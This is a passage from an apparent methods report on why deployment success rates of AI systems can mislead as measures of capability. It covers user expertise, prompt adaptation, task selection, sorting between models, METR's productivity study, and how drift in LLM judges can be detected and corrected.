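Anthropic's tenure regressions use a single week of data, so they belong in the last row. They can't separate the effect of practice from the qualities of early adopters, because within one week a user's sign-up date determines their tenure. Anthropic expects to separate these explanations better over time. Following the same people for longer will help account for users who leave, but it will also mix the effect of practice with the effect of new models released in the meantime.

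Estimating $\tau$ requires an assumption from outside the data. The most practical one is probably that newcomers are equally skilled from month to month, which makes $\kappa$ zero. The change in newcomers' first-week success then measures the change in the system. This assumption would have been poor in February 2026, when a television campaign brought in many of the newcomers.

A jump in every cohort on the day of a release is easier to interpret, because practice and new kinds of user change success rates gradually or only in some cohorts. A deployment that learns continually may show no such jump. If it also stores memory about each user, $\lambda$ includes the system's own learning as well.

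### Expertise at the task

The gap between novices and everyone else is larger than the gap between new and experienced users. In its *Agentic coding* study, Anthropic had Claude rate each user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Verified success required evidence such as passing tests. Novice sessions reached it 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Novice sessions also reached at least partial success less often, at 77% compared with 91–92%.

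The researchers estimated the gaps behind these figures by comparing sessions that involved the same kind of work and the same subject, fell in the same band of estimated value and took place in the same month. They also compared users in software occupations only with each other, and everyone else only with each other. Even with these factors held constant, a ten-point rise in the novice share would lower the verified success rate by 1.3 to 1.8 points.

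The novice share can rise without any new users, because the rating applies to a person at a particular task. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they know which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. If a system encourages people to try unfamiliar work, a larger share of its sessions will be novice sessions.

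Expertise seems to matter a good deal when something goes wrong. Among sessions with clear evidence of trouble, such as errors or failed tests, the verified success rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Novices gave up on 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The same system can therefore look better at recovering from mistakes because its users have become more expert.

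Claude rates expertise from the finished transcript, so the rating can't prove that expertise caused the success. The classifier looks at how precisely users frame their instructions, what they ask Claude to verify, and whether they correct Claude more often than Claude corrects them. A user who asks Claude to run the tests looks more expert, and the test results then count towards verified success, so the two measures partly reflect the same behaviour. The looser measure of success, which doesn't need such evidence, still shows a gap of about 14 points. But it also depends on the transcript, and a session that goes smoothly may make the user look more competent.

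Using corrections to rate users' expertise is a particular problem in a time series. An improved system makes fewer mistakes for users to correct, so the same user might get a lower expertise rating after an upgrade. A provider that stratified by this rating would be sorting sessions partly by how the system behaved, which is the same mistake as sorting them by length. Rating expertise from the opening request alone would be safer.

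Occupation makes less difference. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software occupations reached verified success, compared with 29% of other users' sessions. Success rose in both groups over the seven months of the study, and the gap between them stayed the same. A change in each group's share of sessions therefore can't explain the whole rise, but better models, practice or different tasks within each group could.

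### How people adapt their prompts

A better system can change how people write prompts, which also affects success. The clearest measurement comes from a December 2023 experiment with two OpenAI image generators, DALL-E 2 and its successor DALL-E 3. The method is still useful, although the models are old.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, showed each of 1,893 participants a target image and asked them to reproduce it as closely as possible, using at least ten prompts in 25 minutes. The researchers assigned the images and models at random and didn't tell participants which model they had. Participants couldn't choose an easier task, so the design separates prompting from task choice. The researchers scored each generated image by its similarity to the target, which they computed with a neural network that represents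 images as lists of numbers.

Participants with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than those with DALL-E 2, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To find out how much of the gain came from the prompts, the researchers reran each group's prompts on both models. Every figure in the table is the gain over DALL-E 2 prompts run on DALL-E 2.

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
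|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

DALL-E 3 added 0.0084 with the old prompts, which is 51% of the total gain. Switching to prompts written for DALL-E 3 added nearly all of the rest. The reported p-value for this prompting effect is 0.024, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so the even split is only approximate. The new prompts were longer and more detailed, and they brought no statistically significant gain on DALL-E 2, which was less able to follow them.

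The size of a capability change also depends on which inputs stay fixed. In the table, moving from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 adds 0.0084 with the old prompts and 0.0144, or 88% of the total gain, with the new ones. Both figures count as capability changes because each compares the two models on identical inputs. A provider that tested a new model only on prompts from the baseline period would get the smaller figure and underestimate what people can do with the model once they have adapted to it.

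People in this experiment adapted their prompts by trial and error within a single session. The gains from prompting didn't differ detectably between stronger and weaker participants, so they weren't limited to a skilled minority. Jahani and colleagues caution that they studied only one pair of models, one kind of output and short-term behaviour. The 51% figure shouldn't be applied to chatbots or coding agents, where a vague first request can still succeed after a few exchanges.

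A third group of participants used DALL-E 3 while the language model GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. The rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2, often because GPT-4 added irrelevant details or changed the meaning. The rewriting happens after the user submits a prompt, so it is part of the system, and turning it off would count as a capability change even though the image model stayed the same. A provider that logs only the rewritten prompts would probably mistake that change for a change in how its users write.

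## How users choose harder tasks as a system improves

When a system improves, people change the tasks they bring to it as well as the prompts they write. They give it work that they used to do themselves or leave undone, and much of that work is harder. The success rate can therefore stay the same despite a large gain in capability.

### Why a better system draws harder tasks

Handing over a task costs time, because the user has to describe it and then check the result. It makes sense to bring a task only when the expected gain exceeds that cost. Let $L$ be the number of hours the task would take by hand, $a$ the fraction of that time the user spends on describing and checking, and $p$ the chance that the system succeeds. A success saves $L$ hours, and after a failure the user does the task by hand anyway, so the expected net saving is

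$$(p - a)L .$$

A task is worth bringing if $p$ is greater than $a$. A better system raises $p$, which makes more tasks worth bringing. These are mostly hard tasks, because $p$ was already greater than $a$ for the easy ones.

For an invented example, let success depend only on length:

$$p(L) = \frac{1}{1 + L/h} ,$$

where $h$ is the length of task that the system completes half the time. Longer tasks save more when they work but fail more often, so there is a best length to hand over. The net saving is largest where $h^2/(L+h)^2 = a$, which gives

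$$L^* = h\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt a} - 1\right), \qquad p(L^*) = \sqrt a .$$

The success rate at the best length doesn't depend on $h$. Users who choose this way pick task lengths in proportion to what the system can do, and the share that succeeds depends only on how much effort the tasks take to set up and check.

In an example with two equally large groups of users, one group spends four ninths of a task's length on describing and checking it, and the other spends a quarter. With $h = 2$, the first group does best with 1-hour tasks and the second with 2-hour tasks. When $h$ doubles to 4, the first group moves to 2-hour tasks and the second to 4-hour tasks.

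| Task length | Old system | New system, before users adjust | New system, after users adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 67% | 80% | not brought |
| 2 hours | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 hours | not brought | not brought | 50% |
| Average | 58% | 73% | 58% |

Capability has doubled, but the overall success rate ends where it started. Only the 2-hour tasks show the gain, with success rising from 50% to 67%. These tasks come from different users before and after the improvement, which doesn't affect the comparison here because success depends only on task length, but might in real data. The formula gives the old system a 33% success rate on 4-hour tasks, but a provider couldn't learn this from its logs because no one gave the old system tasks of that length.

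The middle column matters because users take time to adjust. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and that this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. If users take as long to trust an improved system, the success rate in the example jumps to 73% and then gradually falls back to 58%. On a chart, the system would seem to improve briefly and then decline, although it kept all of its gain.

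A deployed system that learns may improve steadily, with its users' choice of tasks always lagging behind. If $h$ doubles every year and users choose tasks that suited the system three months ago, the success rate in this example settles at 62% while capability keeps doubling. The rate depends on how fast the system improves rather than on how capable it has become.

The success rate can also fall because handing over a task takes users less time. If a better display of results cut the time the second group spends on each handed-over task from 25% to 16% of the task's length, that group would move from 2-hour to 3-hour tasks on the old system, and its success rate would drop from 50% to 40%. Lower prices or looser usage limits could have a similar effect.

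Real users seem more cautious than this. By Claude's estimates, the average Claude.ai task takes 3.1 hours by hand and about 15 minutes with Claude, so $a$ would be roughly 8%. The formula then predicts that users would choose tasks with a 29% chance of success, but the observed rate was 67%. Either failures do more harm than wasting those 15 minutes, for instance because users miss some errors, or users would benefit from bringing harder tasks but don't yet do so. Anthropic takes the second view of coding agents and describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

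Users seem to benefit more from AI on harder tasks. Appel and colleagues estimated that Claude speeds up work ninefold when the prompt takes 12 years of schooling to understand, and twelvefold at 16 years. Claude succeeds slightly less often on the more demanding tasks, but their speed-up was still larger after the researchers discounted it by the chance of success.

### When users learn what to avoid

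Users' choice of tasks can also raise the success rate with no gain in capability. Suppose new users of the old system, with $h = 2$, start by trying equal numbers of 1-hour, 2-hour and 8-hour tasks. The overall success rate is 46%, but only 20% of the 8-hour tasks succeed. If users are disappointed and stop bringing the 8-hour tasks after a few weeks, the overall rate rises to 58%.

A provider that sorts sessions by length would catch this, because the success rates for 1-hour and 2-hour tasks haven't changed. But it would miss users learning which tasks of the same length the system handles well. Suppose half of the 2-hour tasks involve well-documented code, where the system succeeds 70% of the time, and half involve undocumented code, where it succeeds 30% of the time. If users learn to stop giving it the undocumented code, the success rate on 2-hour tasks rises from 50% to 70%, and the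 provider could mistake this for an improvement in the system.

Selection can bias an adjusted success rate in either direction, and both biases can occur in the same month. The rate understates improvement when users bring harder tasks under the same label. It can also rise without any improvement in the system, because users learn which tasks under that label will fail and stop submitting them.

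### Tasks people choose and tasks a tester assigns

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gives each model the same fixed set of software tasks and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length is about 2 hours. In Anthropic's data on live use, the comparable lengths were 3.5 hours for API calls and, by extrapolation, about 19 hours on Claude.ai.

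Appel and colleagues call task selection a fundamental difference between the two settings. METR assigns the tasks, whereas users choose them based on what they think will work, how much work it takes to set up the problem and how much time a success would save. These correspond closely to $p$, $a$ and $L$ in the model above. If people avoid tasks they expect the system to fail, the observed success rate overstates how well it would do on all the tasks they might have brought. Appel and colleagues think this happens on both platforms, with API customers picking tasks that suit automation and Claude.ai users picking tasks that benefit from several rounds of interaction.

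Selection could also explain why success declines so slowly with task length on Claude.ai. If people bring a ten-hour task only when they have reason to think it will work, the ten-hour tasks in the logs will be easy for their length. The fitted line would then be nearly flat and reach 50% success only at a very long task length. The 19-hour figure may therefore depend heavily on users' judgement about which long tasks to bring.

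Other differences contribute to the gap between 2 hours and 19 hours. The live data cover every kind of work, Claude estimated the task lengths, and chat users can correct mistakes along the way. Nobody has worked out how much of the gap is due to each.

Appel and colleagues warn that a better model need not look better. This applies even to a plot of success against task length, which compares tasks of equal length, because estimated length may not capture all of the added difficulty when users attempt harder tasks. On METR's assigned tasks, the length at which a model succeeds half the time rose from about 2 hours for Sonnet 4.5 to about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out just after the November sample. A gain of that size might show up only faintly in live data.

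### Harder work in Claude Code

Between October 2025 and April 2026, Claude Code sessions moved away from fixing broken code, and the average session's estimated value rose 27%. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, using real job postings as a guide.

Value also rose within the same kind of work, so users moving to more expensive kinds of work doesn't explain the whole increase. The rise was about 43% for sessions that built something new, 34% for those that operated software and 32% for those that fixed code. A provider that stratified by kind of work would have treated October's and April's code fixes as alike, even though April's were worth about a third more.

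A job can cost more simply because it is longer, so a more valuable task isn't necessarily harder for the system. The value estimates also come from a model that reads the transcript. If that model prices what the agent delivered instead of what the user asked for, a better agent will raise the estimates even if users' requests stay the same. Anthropic calls the prices coarse and uses them mainly to compare tasks over time.

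Success rates rose over the same seven months, so in this case harder tasks did not cancel out the improvement. If the tasks did get harder, the success rate would have risen more on tasks of constant difficulty.

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports a 76% success rate in May on the hardest tier of its own staff's tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. These are open-ended problems with no clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. The tier has no upper limit, so its tasks could get much harder and still belong to it. Anthropic notes that changes in workload can move the rates in the short term.

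Under the invented formula, $h$ would have to grow roughly ninefold for success to rise from 26% to 76% on tasks of the same length. On METR's assigned tasks, the 50% point rose from about 2 hours for Sonnet 4.5 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and both models appear on Anthropic's chart. A gain in capability could therefore explain the whole rise in success. The close match may be luck because the formula is invented, but the results on assigned tasks still make it harder to attribute the rise to staff choosing easier problems.

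### New tasks can also be easier

People use a better system partly for work they would not otherwise have done. In an Anthropic survey, the company's engineers and researchers estimated that such tasks made up 27% of their Claude-assisted work. Some of the tasks were ambitious, such as scaling up projects, and others were nice to have, such as interactive dashboards. The staff reported spending slightly less time on each category of task but producing considerably more. The survey relies on people's own estimates of what they would otherwise have done, which are hard to check.

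The dashboards matter for the success rate because they may well be easy. People leave tasks undone because they are too hard or because they aren't worth the time, and a system that reduces the effort required leads users to take on both kinds. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of API errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. A backlog like this can add many sessions of work that is tedious for a person but not especially difficult for the system.

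Tasks on Claude.ai became slightly simpler overall between November 2025 and February 2026, despite the new Opus models. The schooling needed to understand the average prompt fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and the estimated time to do the task by hand fell by about 2 minutes. Anthropic found that the average wage attached to the tasks dropped from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour, mostly because people asked simple factual questions more often and coding moved to the API. Existing users may still have taken on harder tasks, with newcomers and the loss of coding work outweighing this in the average. A provider therefore has to check whether its task mix gets harder as its system improves, rather than assume it does.

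### Sorting between models

When a provider offers several models, users also choose which one to use for each task, which biases any comparison of the models' deployment success rates. In February 2026, paying Claude.ai users chose Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class, for 51% of their usage overall, 55% of computer and mathematical tasks, and 45% of educational tasks.

Sorting of this size distorts success rates only slightly by itself. Suppose there are equal numbers of computer and educational tasks, and two equally good models each succeed on 60% of the computer tasks and 80% of the educational ones. With these shares, Opus would have an overall success rate of 69% and the other model 71%.

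The sorting is stronger between narrower groups of tasks. Anthropic found that Claude.ai users chose Opus for 34% of software developers' tasks but 12% of tutors' tasks. With those shares and the same invented success rates, Opus would score 65% and the other model 71%. The sorting is also stronger among API customers. Opus's share rises by 2.8 percentage points on the API for every extra $10 of hourly wage attached to a task, compared with 1.5 on Claude.ai.

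Sorting by difficulty within a single kind of task could distort success rates more. Suppose users start 100 tasks on the cheaper model, which completes 70, and then open a new session with the stronger model for the 30 that failed. If the stronger model completes 15 of these, its live success rate is 50%, compared with 70% for the cheaper one. But if it can also do the 70 tasks the cheaper model completed, it would have completed 85 of the original 100.

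These choices can also change over time. If a new version of the cheaper model becomes good enough for routine coding, users may move that work to it and leave only the hardest coding with the stronger model. The stronger model's success rate would then fall even though the model hadn't changed.

### How task choice biased METR's experiment

Users' choices can also bias a randomised experiment. In METR's early-2025 study of experienced open-source developers, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI tools (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first study. The developers described each task they intended to do, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

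Random assignment makes the tasks done with AI comparable to those done without it, but only among the tasks that developers submit. In METR's survey, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time.

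A growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, and some of them declined to take part in METR's study. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason, but it had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed.

Selection continued after METR randomly assigned which tasks could be done with AI. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks would have taken the longest, leaving them out makes work without AI look faster than it was.

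METR estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures a likely lower bound on the true speed-up. It believes AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

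*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, examined how large a speed-up might be hidden by selection. It estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using values deliberately chosen to favour a high figure. The estimate therefore shows the effect selection could have and is not a best guess.

METR's study measured time instead of success, and its bias was the opposite of the one to expect in live use. Developers in the study held back tasks that AI was good at, because they might have had to do them without AI. Users of a deployed system face no such risk, so they hold back tasks they expect the system to fail at.

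In both cases, the bias can grow as the system improves. METR expects the selection to get worse as AI capabilities and developers' expectations rise. When a provider compares two periods, a growing bias does not cancel out as a constant one would.

METR is considering several other designs, including assigning the tasks itself and having each developer work always with AI or always without it. The second design would ease the problem of withheld tasks but make it harder to recruit people willing to work without AI.

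### What an adjustment for difficulty can answer

A better system changes what people ask of it, so task difficulty is partly an effect of capability. A success rate adjusted for difficulty, as the rule on when to stratify requires, shows whether the system is better at the same tasks, but not whether people use it for more.

Answering the second question requires another measure, such as the hours of work completed per session. In the first invented example, this is the length of each task multiplied by its chance of success, averaged over the sessions. It doubles from 0.83 to 1.67 hours once users have adjusted to the better system, while the success rate stays at 58%. But this measure doesn't isolate capability either, because it also depends on which tasks users choose. If users had moved to the 2-hour and 4-hour tasks with the old system, it would still have risen, to 1.17 hours, because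 the longer tasks would have made up for more frequent failures.

Adjusting for difficulty works only for tasks that people brought in both of the periods being compared. If an update helps only with tasks longer than three hours, and users respond by bringing 4-hour tasks for the first time, a comparison restricted to 1-hour and 2-hour tasks will show no change. The new 4-hour tasks may be the only evidence of the improvement in the live data, so newly attempted tasks can themselves be a warning sign.

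## Keeping the success measure and the task labels constant

Comparing sessions of equal difficulty works only if "success" and "difficulty" mean the same thing in both periods. If a provider changes what it counts as a session, what it accepts as success, or which model scores and labels sessions, the success rate can change while the system and its users stay the same. Sorting sessions into strata doesn't correct for this, and changed labels can create an apparent improvement in every stratum.

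### The unit counted

Suppose a job takes five steps, each step succeeds 93% of the time, and the job succeeds only if every step does. About 70% of jobs then succeed. A provider that switched from scoring jobs to scoring steps would see its success rate rise from 70% to 93%.

The unit can also change unintentionally. Anthropic labels each of Claude Code's small API calls as a distinct task, so the average API record covers less work as Claude Code's share of the traffic grows. A job that takes 40 calls also counts 40 times as much as a question that takes one.

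Whole conversations aren't a constant unit either. Anthropic found that among conversations that produced a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). If a redesigned interface led users to start a new conversation for each topic, the same work would produce more conversations, and some that had mixed results would be split into separate successes and failures.

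A provider can detect a change in the unit being scored by tracking the number of records per user and the number of turns per record. If either one jumps in the same week as the success rate, the provider should score that week's traffic under both the old and new units. The difference between the two rates is the effect of the change in unit. If every call in a job has the same identifier, the provider can regroup the calls to score them under either unit.

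### The rule for success

In its *Agentic coding* study, Anthropic left out sessions with no clear goal, which made up 7.7% of the sample. This is reasonable, but it makes the success rate depend partly on which sessions the judge puts in that category. Suppose 77 of 1,000 sessions have no clear goal and 600 of the other 923 succeed, a rate of 65%. If rewording the judge's prompt moves 40 failures into the "no clear goal" category, the rate rises to 68%. Also reporting a rate that counts the excluded sessions as failures would expose this, because that rate stays at 60%.

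Forcing the judge to choose between success and failure is a poor way around the problem, because Claude will judge every conversation if it has to, even when the conversation contains little evidence. Anthropic warns of this in its appendix and recommends an explicit "n/a" option.

The study's judged and verified success rates can also show different gaps between the same groups of users. In sessions that produced code, the five-point lead of software occupations on verified success shrinks to one point on at least partial success (89% against 88%). A shift in users between these two groups would therefore change the verified success rate about five times as much as the rate of at least partial success.

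Verified success requires hard evidence. If an update made the agent run tests by default, more successes would leave that evidence, and the verified rate would rise even if the code were no better. Some of the rise could be real, because running tests may also improve the code. A provider should plot verified success, judged success, and the share of judged successes that have hard evidence. If verified success rises while judged success stays flat, the most likely explanation is that more of the successes now leave evidence.

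### Error that varies with the user

Anthropic's suspicion that managers look more successful partly because they confirm results in words is an example of measurement error that varies with the user. For a group of users $g$, let $\theta_g$ be the true success rate, $s_g$ the share of true successes that the measure passes, and $f_g$ the share of failures that it passes by mistake. The reported rate is

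$$p_g = s_g\,\theta_g + f_g\,(1-\theta_g).$$

Suppose managers and engineers both actually succeed in 60% of sessions, and the verified measure counts only the successes that leave hard evidence. Engineers' successes leave such evidence 50% of the time, and managers' successes 60% of the time, because managers more often say that they got what they wanted. The reported rates are then 30% for engineers and 36% for managers. If managers' share of sessions grows from 10% to 40%, the overall reported rate rises from 30.6% to 32.4%, although both groups still succeed in 60% of sessions.

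Comparing managers only with managers would remove this effect, but Anthropic could infer an occupation in only about 70% of sessions. Users' habits can also change within an occupation. If users stop thanking an agent once they get used to it, $s_g$ falls and the system appears to get worse. To detect either problem, people need to rate a sample of sessions from each group, including sessions where the user never comments on the result.

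### The judging model and its prompt

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify conversations for its September 2025 Economic Index report and Sonnet 4.5 for the January 2026 one. Appel and colleagues disclose this in a note and say that different models can classify conversations differently, but that the effects tend to be modest. Between the two reports, the share of Claude.ai conversations in which users handed over a task with little back-and-forth fell from 39% to 32%. The change of classifier may account for some of that drop, but readers can't tell how much without both models' labels for the same conversations. The success question was new in January, so this change didn't affect any trend in success rates, but a later change of classifier could.

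Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how two changes to an AI judge affected its scores for about 1,500 AI assistant responses, each rated from 0 to 1 on five qualities. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge changed the average scores by between −0.01 and +0.07. Telling the same model to be stricter lowered four of the five averages by 0.04 to 0.15. On a second dataset, of summaries, the stricter prompt lowered every average by 0.10 to 0.23. A provider should therefore treat a reworded judge prompt as a new judge.

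Newer judges aren't necessarily stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three openly available models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma model was stricter on a specially constructed set of proposals, but on the wider pool the difference was small and could have been due to chance. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the wider pool the same score, although it still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal.

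Zhang and Yang say the provider can adjust its scores if the new judge is uniformly stricter or more lenient. If the new judge ranks sessions differently, no adjustment of the old scores will reproduce the new ones, so it has to rescore the old sessions. They advise against using a judge that gives nearly everything the same score. They suggest that about 200 judge calls on a fixed sample are enough to tell which case applies. The sample has to come from the provider's own kind of work, because the same Mistral model still distinguished good work from bad when it reviewed code.

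A judge that runs on another company's servers can change without notice. To detect such changes, Li has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of items that people have already rated. The deployed system can't affect those items, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. With 200 items and one rescoring for every five live scores, Li detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 simulated runs on assistant responses and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 items and one rescoring for every 20 live scores, Li detected it in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

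Li found that repeating an ordinary 5% significance test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs on assistant responses where nothing had changed, because each repetition is another chance to be wrong. Li's alternative keeps a running product that starts at 1 and multiplies it after each new score by a factor that averages 1 as long as the judge stays the same. If the judge doesn't change, the chance that the product ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten, however often it is checked. With a higher threshold to allow for testing several qualities at once, this method raised false alarms in 3% of runs.

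Li's monitor is meant to detect falls in quality, so a stricter judge can trigger it by mistake. If a provider is monitoring for capability gains instead, a more lenient judge would cause false alarms, and a stricter one would hide real improvement.

### Task categories

Changing the task labels can raise the success rate in every stratum at once. Suppose that in month 1 of the earlier two-month example, 1,000 of the routine sessions are borderline cases with a 65% success rate, and a new classifier relabels them as hard.

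| Stratum | Sessions, old labels | Rate, old labels | Sessions, new labels | Rate, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 8,000 | 90% | 7,000 | 93.6% |
| Hard | 2,000 | 40% | 3,000 | 48.3% |
| All | 10,000 | 80% | 10,000 | 80% |

The borderline sessions were the least successful of the routine ones but more successful than the average hard one, so moving them to the hard group raises both groups' success rates. The gains are almost the same as in the original example, where the system itself had improved. If the provider then recomputed the overall rate with the old shares of 80% and 20%, it would get 84.5%, a gain of 4.5 points from relabelling alone.

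Categories that a model generates from the data are especially likely to change. Anthropic's privacy-preserving analysis tool can have Claude write a short answer to a question about each conversation, such as what the user is working on, and then group similar answers. Anthropic says that two runs on the same data will produce different groups, and that differences in group size can reflect randomness in Claude's wording. It recommends using a fixed list of categories to measure how common something is, and using the generated groups only to see what each category contains.

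Even with a fixed list of task categories, a new classifier may assign sessions to them differently. The provider can check by having the old and new classifiers label the same stored sessions and counting how many move between each pair of categories. The success rate of the sessions that move shows whether the relabelling would raise or lower each category's rate.

### Difficulty labels

A rater who sees how a session went may call a task hard because the system failed at it. In the extreme case, the rater labels every failed task hard and every successful one routine. The success rate is then 0% on hard tasks and 100% on routine ones, whatever the system can do. Any improvement appears only as a shift from hard tasks to routine ones, which adjusting for difficulty would remove.

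A weaker version of this bias still hides part of the improvement. Suppose users bring 1,000 equally difficult tasks in each period, and the system's success rate rises from 50% to 70%. The rater labels 80% of failures and 20% of successes as hard.

| Label | Tasks before | Rate before | Tasks after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 500 | 80% | 620 | 90.3% |
| Hard | 500 | 20% | 380 | 36.8% |
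| All | 1,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 70% |

With each of the two strata held at a half share, the success rate after the improvement is 63.6%. The adjusted gain is 13.6 points instead of 20, so the adjustment removes almost a third of a real improvement.

Anthropic's data could have this problem, because Claude estimates how long each task would take a person from a transcript that also shows how the session went. Appel and colleagues report that such estimates correlate with actual working time on software tasks, which supports using them to rank tasks. Even with that correlation, Claude could still give the same request a longer estimate after a failed session than after a successful one.

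The rater should therefore see only the opening request and any files that came with it, not the system's response or anything after it. The files matter because "fix this bug" could describe five minutes' work or a week's. The rater will still miss some differences in difficulty, especially when users add tasks partway through a session.

The rater's standard also has to stay the same. If "hard" means hard for current AI systems, raters will relabel tasks from hard to routine as those systems improve. This is the reverse of the earlier relabelling example. It lowers the success rate in both strata even when the system being measured hasn't changed, so it can cancel out a real gain. Defining difficulty by something outside AI, such as the hours a competent professional would need, helps to prevent this.

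The simplest way to keep the standard constant is to use the same model and prompt for every rating. Zhang and Yang kept their judges constant by using openly available models and recording the exact version of each. A provider could do the same for difficulty ratings. If the rater has to be replaced, the new one should rate the stored requests from the baseline period as well as the current ones, so that the provider can compare both periods under a single standard.

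### Checking and correcting the judge

A provider that keeps a sample of old sessions can also estimate how often each judge is wrong and correct the success rate accordingly.

1. Draw sessions at random from every stratum, store them in full, and have people rate them without seeing the judge's verdicts.
2. Run every new judge, or new version of the prompt, on these stored sessions.
3. In each stratum, calculate the share of human-rated successes that each judge passes ($s$) and the share of human-rated failures that it passes ($f$).
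4. Use these error rates to correct the reported rates, then combine the strata.

Privacy rules make the first step hard, and Appel and colleagues acknowledge that the transcripts they were allowed to check don't fully represent the traffic. Human raters are also easy to influence. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) showed them the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges pulls their labels towards it.

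For the correction, suppose the true success rate is 60% and the judge passes 95% of successes and 20% of failures. It reports 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 20% = 65%. Solving the equation for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.65-0.20}{0.95-0.20} = 0.60 .$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and shows that uncorrected scores are too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. For the judge in this example, the error changes direction at a true rate of 80%.

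Now suppose the provider switches to a judge that passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures.

| True success rate | Old judge reports | New judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 58% |
| 64% | 68% | 61.2% |

If the system's true success rate rises from 60% to 64% and the judge changes at the same time, the reported rate falls from 65% to 61.2%. Correcting each figure with its own judge's error rates recovers the four-point gain. If the provider keeps the old judge, the reported rate rises by three points. With constant error rates, the reported change therefore has the right direction but is too small.

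The number of human ratings limits the correction's precision. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a corrected rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ±5.4 points with 100 human-rated successes and 100 human-rated failures, however many sessions the judge has scored. Reducing the margin to one point would take nearly 6,000 ratings. Comparing two periods requires far fewer ratings if the provider keeps the same judge, because most of the uncertainty cancels. With the same 200 ratings, the four-point gain has a margin of about half a point. If the judge changes and the provider checks each judge on its own 200 sessions, the margin is about 7.6 points, which is larger than the gain. Checking both judges on the same sessions reduces this margin to the extent that they make the same mistakes.

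Correcting each stratum separately leaves fewer ratings for each correction. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a model judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate of how well the judge spotted missing items relied on only three human-labelled items that were missing from it. Three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero. A provider may have to combine small strata, after checking as far as it can that the judge errs at similar rates in them.

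Judges can make different errors on different subjects and on different systems' answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on maths and biology questions with known answers. The difference $s - f$ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that can't tell right from wrong. For one of the judges, Mistral Large, it was 0.40 on Gemma's maths answers and 0.52 on Qwen's. In biology, it was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

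Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model gave a difference close to zero, but with an interval more than 100 points wide, because the judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers.

This is a serious problem for a provider watching for capability gains, because when the system improves, the judge is in effect scoring a new model. Suppose the true success rate stays at 60%, but the system's failures become more convincing and the judge passes 30% of them instead of 20%. The reported rate then rises from 65% to 69%. The stored sessions can't reveal this, because they contain only the old system's failures. People therefore also have to rate a sample of current sessions, and do so regularly if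 the system learns continually.

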